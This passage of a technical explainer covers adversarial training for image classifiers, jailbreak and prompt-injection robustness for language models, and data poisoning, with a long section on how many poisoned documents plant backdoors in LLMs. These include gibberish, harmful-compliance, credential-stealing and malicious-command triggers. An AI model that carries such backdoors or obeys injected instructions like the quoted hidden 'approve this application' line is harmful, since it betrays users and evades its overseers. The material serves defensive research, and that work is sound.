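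For stickers, the company would change steps 2 and 3. The engineers would pick a region covering 5% of the sign and let only the pixels inside it change, to any value. They would run the search for several positions and keep the altered photograph with the highest loss. They would also vary the apparent distance and the lighting, because the sticker has to work on a real road. These are small changes to the code, but the standard program does not include them.

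### TRADES and its weight

The min-max objective has no separate setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the errors a model makes under attack into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural errors are images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary errors are images that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

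L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max L(f(x), f(x′)), with the maximum over all x′ in A(x)

The first term compares the model's answer on the clean image with the label. The second compares the model's answers on the clean and altered images. Because the second term doesn't use the label, developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

Developers usually measure the difference in the second term with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes TRADES in this form, with β for the weight 1/λ. Suppose a model gives a stop sign a 90% probability of being a stop sign, and the attack lowers this to 60%, with the rest on one other class. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the second term, the KL divergence, is about 0.31 before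 weighting. The total is 0.42 if the second term has a weight of 1, and 1.97 if it has a weight of 6. At the higher weight, almost 95% of the total comes from the second term, so training works mostly on making the two answers agree.

The search for x′ is the same as in PGD, except that Zhang and colleagues first add a tiny amount of random noise to the clean image. Without the noise, the two answers would be identical at the start. Their difference and its gradient would both be zero, so the search would never move.

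They trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with ten search steps and different weights, then attacked it with twenty steps of PGD. These are some of the results:

| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight in TRADES rises, each gain in robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and adds about 18 points of robust accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but adds only 6 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed, so a team has to measure this trade-off on its own data. A model trained with TRADES also needs careful testing, since some settings can hide the gradients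 that an attack relies on and make the model look more robust than it is.

### What the training costs

Each step of the search needs a forward pass through the network, which computes the answer and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. With ten search steps and one weight update, adversarial training needs eleven of each, compared with one of each for ordinary training. If the sign company's ordinary training takes a day, adversarial training takes about eleven days. TRADES needs slightly more computation because it also processes the clean image. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

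A one-step search needs only about two passes of each kind, so researchers have worked hard to make it reliable. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several such methods with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. At the smallest budget, a one-step method called N-FGSM reached 22.7% robust accuracy, only 1.1 points below ten-step PGD's 23.8%. At the largest budget, PGD still had 4.1%, while N-FGSM had fallen to zero. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist only the one-step attack. AAER, the remedy proposed in the same work, kept 3.5% at that budget, which is still too low to be much use in a product.

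Longer training doesn't always help either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) follows a network through training with ten-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images jumped after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when the training program first cut the size of its weight updates. It then fell substantially as training continued, a pattern called robust overfitting. The team can keep a copy of the weights from before the fall, but to find that point it has to attack its validation images throughout training, which adds computation.

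### The best results on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark and AutoAttack as its standard tool.

In early April 2026, a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The table compares it with older entries and with the leader for CIFAR-100, which RobustBench ranks separately at the same budget.

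| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Leader in April 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Leader in April 2026 | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image, so adversarial training clearly helps, and the method has improved a great deal since 2017. But the best model still gets more than a quarter of the attacked images wrong on a task with ten classes, where the attack changes brightness by at most 8 steps. With 100 classes, the share is more than half.

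The second-ranked model on RobustBench adds an operation called MeanSparse to an already trained network. Its AutoAttack score, 75.28%, is higher than the top-ranked model's, but an attack designed for MeanSparse reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated.

Much of the recent progress has come from scaling up training. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict robustness from the size of the model, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. They found that earlier leading methods had used more computation than they needed to reach their level of robustness. They trained their own model with an additional 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the number of photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set.

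On the leaderboard, a smaller network trained with 20 million synthetic images has 67.3% robust accuracy, a larger one trained with 50 million has 70.7%, and the leader, larger again and trained with 300 million, has 73.7%. Using fifteen times as many synthetic images and a much larger network thus added 6.4 points, though the networks and training methods differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. At this rate, scale alone looks like a poor way to close the remaining gap.

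### The price in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues give a toy example of a task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in successive strips of width ε. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly makes no errors on clean inputs. But an attacker who can move the number by ε can always reach a neighbouring strip, so under attack this classifier is wrong every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, both on clean inputs and under attack. This is the best possible robust accuracy for the task, but the classifier is useless for most purposes.

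The example proves that a conflict can exist, but not that it exists for photographs. A person can still read a road sign after every pixel has changed slightly. In practice, part of the loss of accuracy comes from the task itself, and part from networks and datasets that are too small for the harder problem.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of the 186 adversarially trained models then listed on RobustBench with that of undefended models. Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but omit this baseline. Compared with undefended models of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and the threat model. The gap was 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget and 8.5 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Against the best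 undefended model of any design, the average gaps ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points, but some of those models had learned from very large outside datasets, so the same-architecture comparison better isolates the effect of the defence.

The leading CIFAR-10 model scores only 1.1 points below RobustBench's ordinary model on unaltered images, but this gap seems to understate the trade-off. The leading model needed a larger network and 300 million more images, and it still scores almost 6 points below the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.5%.

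Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of all inputs are attacked, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

With the figures in the table, the leading model makes fewer errors than the ordinary one once about 1.5% of inputs are attacked. For TRADES, the older robust model, the threshold is nearly 16%. Few roads have stickers on that large a share of their signs, so judging by the number of errors alone, a company choosing between ordinary training and TRADES would usually do better with ordinary training. But the formula treats all errors alike, and an attacker will choose the errors that do the most damage. Missing one stop sign because of a sticker may matter more than misreading ten parking signs.

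Developers can also combine two networks. MixedNUTS, sixth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, mixes the answers of an ordinary and a robust classifier and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of RobustBench's ordinary model and its robust accuracy is 4 points below the leader's, but it requires running both networks. Other recent defences still lose some clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised one network's robust accuracy by 5 points with a modest loss of clean accuracy, a trade-off the paper calls common in adversarial training.

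### A guarantee from a vote under noise

The robust accuracies given so far show only that particular attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Its method makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer.

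The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability pA and the second most common has probability pB, then no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the result of the vote:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. Suppose σ = 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop" and 10% "yield". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

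The guarantee works because the attacker can move the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that the move would do the most harm to a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for that classifier, a change of size 0.3 would lower the vote for "stop" from 90% to about 75%, and the vote would reach 50% only at 0.64. They also prove that the formula is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

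The proof makes no assumption about the network, so the method works even for very large networks. But the network has to recognise noisy pictures, so the developer has to train it on such pictures. The exact probabilities are unknown, so the developer estimates them from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit for pA. This leaves a small chance, which the developer can choose, that a certificate is wrong. Each vote requires a forward pass, which is a problem for a car that has to read a sign in a fraction of a second.

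More noise can give a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best model for a radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Guarantees for the ℓ∞ budget have also greatly reduced clean accuracy. One entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is proven to withstand every allowed change on 32.24% of the test images, but its clean accuracy is 44.73%.

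For the sign company, the main difficulty is that the guarantee covers only changes with a small ℓ2 size. A sticker that turns 204 pixels of a greyscale picture from black to white has an ℓ2 size of √204, or about 14.3, which is 22 times the certified radius in the example. The certificate would be correct but would not cover such a sticker. The company would need one of the certified defences that researchers have built for patches in a small region of an image.

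### When the attacker does something else

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the changes in A(x). Its main weakness is that it gives no assurance against changes the threat assessment left out, and such omissions happen easily. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along a sharp black-and-white edge by 255 brightness steps. A viewer would not notice the shift, but the change is about 32 times the usual budget of 8, so training within that budget never covers it.

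Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against ℓ∞ changes, and it also showed considerable resistance to ℓ2 changes. But its accuracy dropped sharply once the ℓ∞ changes slightly exceeded the budget used in training. A company that sets the limit for stickers at 5% therefore shouldn't assume that its model will handle 7% almost as well.

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which argues for a new research goal, cites a benchmark that tested defences on a wide range of attacks, including some that the defences had not been built for. These defences were designed to cope with several attacks or with unforeseen ones. The best of them had 3.30% robust accuracy against the attack that worked best on it.

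Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, identifies the benchmark as one with nine types of attack at twenty strengths, and notes that the worst-case results are below random guessing. In his own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy against the worst type of attack was 23.5 points lower than the average over all types. The exact number deserves some caution because he is a single researcher testing with his own software, but it is consistent with the benchmark's results. Average accuracy over all attacks therefore provides little assurance when an attacker can choose which one to use.

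A developer can train against more kinds of change by running a separate search for each type of attack on every photograph, then training on the worst result. With three types and ten search steps each, every update needs about 31 forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for a single type. The developer also has to know the types in advance. Dai and colleagues think it unlikely that any single model can withstand all present and future attacks, and the evidence so far seems to support this.

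They therefore propose that developers aim for resilience as well as robustness. Their definition has four conditions, which come into play when an attacker discovers a new type of attack:

- The model's error on the attacks it already knew stays below a limit δₖ.
- Its error on the new attack stays below a looser limit δᵤ.
- Within a short time Δt, the developer has a new model whose error is below δₖ on all the attacks, including the new one.
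- Its error on clean inputs stays below a limit throughout.

In the easier version of the problem, called continual adaptive robustness, the developer learns exactly how the new attack works, for instance from a published paper. In the harder version, the developer has only the altered inputs that turn up while the system is in use.

Suppose vandals start to use reflective tape that looks different at night. The sign company has to notice the change, collect or simulate examples, retrain the model, test it and get it into every car. If retraining alone takes eleven days, Δt is at least eleven days. Meeting the definition wouldn't make the first accident less likely, because the second condition allows a weaker defence in the meantime, so the company would still need the map check.

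The position paper describes a goal but does not build a system that achieves it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) presents what it calls the first dedicated defence for the easier version. The defence updates a model to resist a new attack while limiting how much resistance to old ones it loses. According to Talluri, the experiments covered more than 100 combinations of attacks and the method retained old defences better, but it offers no guarantee against types of attack absent from its training.

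### Training language models

The same objective applies to a language model, but the inner search is harder because tokens are discrete and cannot change by small amounts as pixels can. There is also no natural ε, because an attacker can reword a whole request and keep its meaning. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore exclude many real jailbreaks.

For jailbreaks, the set A(x) contains different ways to make the same harmful request. The developer searches for versions that get the model to comply and trains it to refuse them. Talluri describes two search methods. GCG, by Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to choose tokens for a string added to the end of a request. PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and succeeds 60–80% of the time with about 20 queries. The developer also trains the model on ordinary requests,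 because it could otherwise resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. Needless refusals are the equivalent of lost accuracy on clean inputs.

To defend against prompt injection, the developer trains the model on documents that contain planted instructions. For the recruiter's system from the first section, one training example would pair a request to score a CV with a CV that has "approve this application" hidden in it. The correct output is the score the CV would deserve without the hidden line. Training makes the model more likely to give that score and less likely to follow the hidden instruction. It doesn't give the model a separate channel for instructions, so David C's warning still applies, and an attack with unfamiliar wording may get through.

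Results for defended language models, like those for image models, depend heavily on how the tester searches for attacks. Many attacks look for text that makes the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, on the assumption that the harmful answer will follow. Geisler and colleagues, whose work Talluri summarises, replaced this target with one based on the model's whole range of likely answers. This raised the attack success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%, so a developer who had tested only with the older target would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

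AgentDojo, a test for models that use tools, provides a rough equivalent of the two kinds of accuracy for prompt injection. It has 97 tasks and 629 cases of injected instructions. According to Talluri, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 69% of the tasks without an attack and 45% under attack. The second figure measures how often the model still completed the user's task, not how often the attacker succeeded. A model can complete the user's task and also follow the injected instruction, so a developer who trains against injection has to measure both rates.

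## Protecting training from poisoned data and models

Adversarial training assumes that the training images and labels are sound and that the attacker acts only after the model is trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies some of the training examples, and the learning algorithm fits them as it was designed to.

Researchers write this as a problem with two levels:

attacker: choose P to make G(θ*) as large as possible

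learner: θ* = the weights with the lowest average loss on D and P together

Here D is the clean training data, P is a set of poisoned examples that the threat model allows, and G is the attacker's gain from the finished model. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, typically measures this gain on untainted data. The poisoned examples matter to the attacker only through their effect on the model's weights.

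Solving the attacker's half of the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because testing each choice of P requires training a model on it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an approximation for deep networks that avoids solving the learner's half in full. Simple attacks such as BadNets skip the optimisation.

### What the attacker can gain

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) shows that the same two-level formula covers backdoors, attacks on overall accuracy and attacks on chosen inputs. They differ mainly in what the attacker counts as a gain.

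An attacker who wants to make the sign recogniser useless tries to raise its error on all signs. The damage depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so adding clean data reduces it. For example, suppose a learner only computes the average of 1,000 measurements, all equal to 10. An attacker who replaces ten of them with 510 moves the average to 15. With 10,000 measurements, the same ten false values would move it only to 10.5.

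Experiments on real models roughly agree. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), an attack on simple classifiers needed a poison budget of 10% on one dataset and 15% on another before the poisoned models did hardly better than guessing. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared them with clean models of the same size. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly, and found that its relative increase roughly followed a power law:

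increase ≈ C × (share of poison)ᵃ

If training responded smoothly to poison, the exponent a would be 2, and halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured damage did grow with the share, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length, so developers can't count on that reduction.

Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, as NIST's taxonomy points out, but by then the team has already paid for the training. The taxonomy also describes a harder case, in which some detectors that protect industrial plants learn from data collected while the plant runs. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal.

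An attacker with a narrower aim might want the recogniser to misread the speed-limit sign on a particular street. If the attacker controls labels, a few wrongly labelled photographs of that sign may be enough, so most research studies the harder case where the attacker controls only the pictures or files. Malware detection is an example, because anybody can submit a file to a security company but the company's own tools label it. Language models are also vulnerable to targeted attacks. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), poisoning 2% of a reasoning model's training data made an attack on one chosen task succeed more than 80% of the time, with little change in benchmark scores.

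With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and can use it on any input. The model has to learn both the planted behaviour and to show it only when the trigger is present. A backdoored model can therefore do as well as a clean one on ordinary test data.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier experiments on poisoning the pre-training of language models gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so the attack looked less practical as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

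The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

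The deliberately harmless backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well across model sizes even though this share fell by a factor of more than 20.

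Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

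The example of the average suggests a reason. Every clean measurement moves the average back towards 10, but clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to follow it with something else. This can't be the whole explanation, because further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

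The result has clear limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and the largest model was small compared with leading systems. The pre-trained models did not go through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic's own account of the work leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

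### Why a percentage can mislead an assessment

Suppose a developer's threat assessment rules out any source that could supply less than 0.1% of the training text. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, this limit is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. An attacker could stay under the limit with 600 times as many documents as the backdoor needed.

The sign company has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It assumed that an attacker could control 200 of its 100,000 photographs, or 0.2%. If it buys another 100,000 from a trusted supplier, the attacker's share falls to 0.1%, but the attacker still controls 200. The purchase should help against an attack on overall accuracy but may do nothing against a backdoor.

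The company should therefore record both the number and the share of examples that each source could control. It shouldn't use 250 as a safe limit, because that number was found for one backdoor in one kind of model. Needing only a few examples also doesn't make an attack trivial. Anthropic thinks attackers' main difficulty was already getting any chosen text into a training set, since someone with one web page guaranteed to be included could make that page longer.

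### What later experiments changed

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of poisoned examples affects a more dangerous backdoor. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that operates software tools to steal the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. Again, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.

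An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples relative to clean ones makes the backdoor easier to find. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually began to attack without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 such backdoors stayed almost entirely hidden on ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when clean examples were at least as numerous.

Other attacks have needed far fewer examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of about 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small files of additional weights that change a larger model's behaviour. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer with a 7-billion-parameter model.

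An attack's success also depends on the training settings. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of poisoned models that differed only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. All 16 successful attacks used the higher rate. An outside attacker usually can't choose this setting and may not know it, so a count from someone else's experiment poorly predicts what will happen in a particular training run. Chance also affects the result. In one group of four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, with the same data and nearly identical final losses, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

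In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up the question of later training, which Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned only the pre-training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used entirely clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program.

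With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that appears in users' requests, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model's success rate was only 10.5%. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

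The 0.1% share of poison in this attack amounted to around 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the success rate fell to 1.4%, a result from a single training run. The claim that a few hundred documents are enough therefore does not hold for this attack, although even a 1.4% rate could matter for an agent with many users.

| Work | Training stage | Poisoned examples | Result |
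|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | 250 | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training | 2,500 | Malicious command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Theft of credentials in many runs, none below 750 |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | 90 | About 91% average success |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Training an adapter | 23, or 15 or fewer for the larger model | Reliable backdoor |

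The safest assumption for a threat assessment is that a larger clean dataset gives little protection against a backdoor, and that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can vary by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Knowing where the data came from

Attackers can poison a public dataset cheaply. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would cost about $60.

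A provenance record lists where each example came from, when the company collected it and who labelled it. The company can also store a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing even one pixel value produces a different hash. If the sign company downloads its 40,000 public photographs again next year, it can compare the hashes and reject any picture that somebody has swapped.

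Computing hashes takes very little computation. The main drawback is lost data. Honest website owners also crop and recompress their pictures, which changes the hashes, and the company then has to check or drop those pictures. The method also works only if a picture was clean when the company first hashed it, because a picture that an attacker uploaded before then will always match its hash.

Text from a trustworthy website can also be poisoned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that outsiders place on other people's web pages and traces whether it survives collection and filtering. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such text can get into a realistic training set. Provenance records are still worth keeping, because they let a team that learns of an attack find and remove everything from the bad source. Without them, the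 team might have to discard the whole dataset.

### Filtering out suspicious examples

Filters rely on poisoned examples being different from ordinary ones. One early method trains a model with and without a given example and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy. Testing each of the sign company's 100,000 photographs this way would take more than 270 years if each needed a one-day training run. The method would also miss a well-made backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary photographs unchanged. Later methods look for outliers or clusters of similar examples, which takes much less computation.

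*TraceGuard* (2026) gives a reason to think filters can detect poisoned data. An attack works only if the poisoned examples together change what the model learns, so at least some of them must share a pattern that pushes the model in the attacker's direction. Attackers can't remove every trace of that pattern without disabling the attack. Filters therefore always have something to find, though finding it among billions of documents may still be hard.

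Hu and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, and the file paths that triggered it looked ordinary too. They conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. A filter that catches fewer can still force the attacker to plant more. If 250 documents must get through and the filter removes 90%, the attacker has to plant 2,500. If it removes 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000. This assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who finds a style that the filter never catches has to plant only 250.

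Filters also remove good data. A photograph of a rusty sign behind a branch is an outlier, but the recogniser needs such images in its training data.

### Limiting the influence of each example

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it, by changing the algorithm so that no small group of examples has much influence. If the learner that computes an average discards the ten highest and ten lowest values, its result returns to 10. Some training methods similarly leave out the examples with the highest losses. They assume that the poisoned examples are a minority and that the model fits them badly. Once a model has learned a backdoor, however, it fits the poisoned examples well, so their losses no longer stand out.

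Robust aggregation applies the same idea when many parties jointly train a model by sending updates to a coordinator. The coordinator might take the median of the proposed changes to each weight instead of the average. A few malicious parties then have little effect as long as most parties are honest. However, honest parties with unusual data, such as those in a region with its own road signs, also lose influence. An attacker can also poison the data of honest parties. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* cites an experiment in which this kind of attack succeeded more than 85% of the time with less than 10% of the data poisoned. Defences designed for malicious parties failed to catch it.

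Differential privacy, a technique for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset, also limits poisoning. During training, the developer caps how much each example can contribute to a weight update, then adds random noise to the total. In its strict form, the method guarantees that one additional example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most F, and n additional examples by at most Fⁿ.

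With F = 1.1, ten poisoned photographs can multiply the probability by at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If clean training had a 1% chance of producing a model that misreads a certain sign, the attacker could raise it to at most 2.6%. With 200 photographs, the factor is about 190 million, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. A small F also requires a lot of noise, which lowers accuracy, usually most for rare kinds of sign.

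### A guarantee from separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that limits the influence of each training example, which guarantees that each answer will withstand a certain amount of poisoned data. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' answers by vote.

The split has to follow a fixed rule. Levine and Feizi compute a number from each example, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values, and use it to choose the part that example goes into. Because the choice depends only on the example, an attacker who inserts one picture can't move others into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. One inserted or removed example then changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

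Suppose there are 50 parts, and 34 models vote "stop", 12 vote "yield" and 4 choose other signs. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from "stop" to "yield". Ten of them can change the result to 24 to 22 at most, so "stop" still wins. An eleventh would make it 23 to 23, and a fixed rule for ties would decide. In general, the number of insertions or removals that an answer can withstand is

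(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with the runner-up receiving one additional vote if it would win a tie. A picture that the attacker alters counts twice, as one removal and one insertion. The lead of 34 to 12 therefore covers ten inserted pictures but only five altered ones.

The developer doesn't have to know whether the data are already poisoned. If the current training set contains up to ten inserted pictures, the 34-to-12 vote guarantees that the models would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors. The team can count the votes for a sign with a trigger as it would for any other sign. The guarantee covers only the effect of the poison, so the answer may still be wrong for other reasons.

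The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. On CIFAR-10, the small photographs used to test adversarial training, each of the 50 models was right 56% of the time, and their vote was right 70% of the time. For at least half the test pictures, the vote was correct and inserting or removing up to nine training examples could not change it. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and this guarantee covered only five insertions or removals, because the weaker models agreed less often.

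Levine and Feizi also ran tests on 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes, which is close to the sign company's problem. With 50 parts, clean accuracy was 89.2%, and half the pictures could withstand 20 insertions or removals. With 100 parts of about 390 pictures each, clean accuracy dropped to 55.9%.

The sign company wants protection against 200 poisoned photographs, which requires the winning answer to lead by about 400 votes. Even if every model agreed, the company would need at least 400 models, each trained on no more than 250 photographs. It would need twice as many if the attacker replaced existing photographs instead of adding new ones. Judging by the German signs, the models would be too inaccurate to use. They would also all have to run on the small chip in the car each time a sign comes into view.

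The results improve a lot if the company trusts the pictures and doubts only the labels. All the models can then learn general visual features from all the pictures, and only the labels need to be split into separate parts. On the German signs, 400 parts gave 95.8% clean accuracy, and the predictions for half the pictures could withstand 176 wrong labels. This is nearly the protection the company wants, but it would cover only captions copied from public websites. Having its own staff label those 40,000 photographs would remove the same threat more directly.

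*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better guarantees than the partition defence by using each example in several models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the partition defence is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that each model makes the best use of its data. This depends on a conjecture that nobody has proved in general. If the conjecture is right, further progress has to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

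The method looks impractical for large language models, because a guarantee against 250 inserted documents would require training about 500 separate models, each on a five-hundredth of the text.

### Scanning and repairing a suspect model

If poison gets past the earlier defences, a team can examine the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that detect poisoned models, recognise inputs containing a trigger or retrain the model to behave normally. These methods need access to the weights and a small set of clean data. The company that trained the model usually has both, but a customer who only queries it does not have the weights.

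Pallakonda and colleagues tried several ways to expose their credential-stealing models. When they made the choice of each token more random than usual, the model sometimes attacked without its trigger, which a tester with access to the weights can notice. An additional round of training made this rarer, so a careful attacker can weaken the test. They also compared the suspect model's weights with those of a harmless model trained by the same recipe. A company that hosts models could do this, but most users have neither the recipe nor the computing power. Checking each action before the model carries it out needs no access to the weights.

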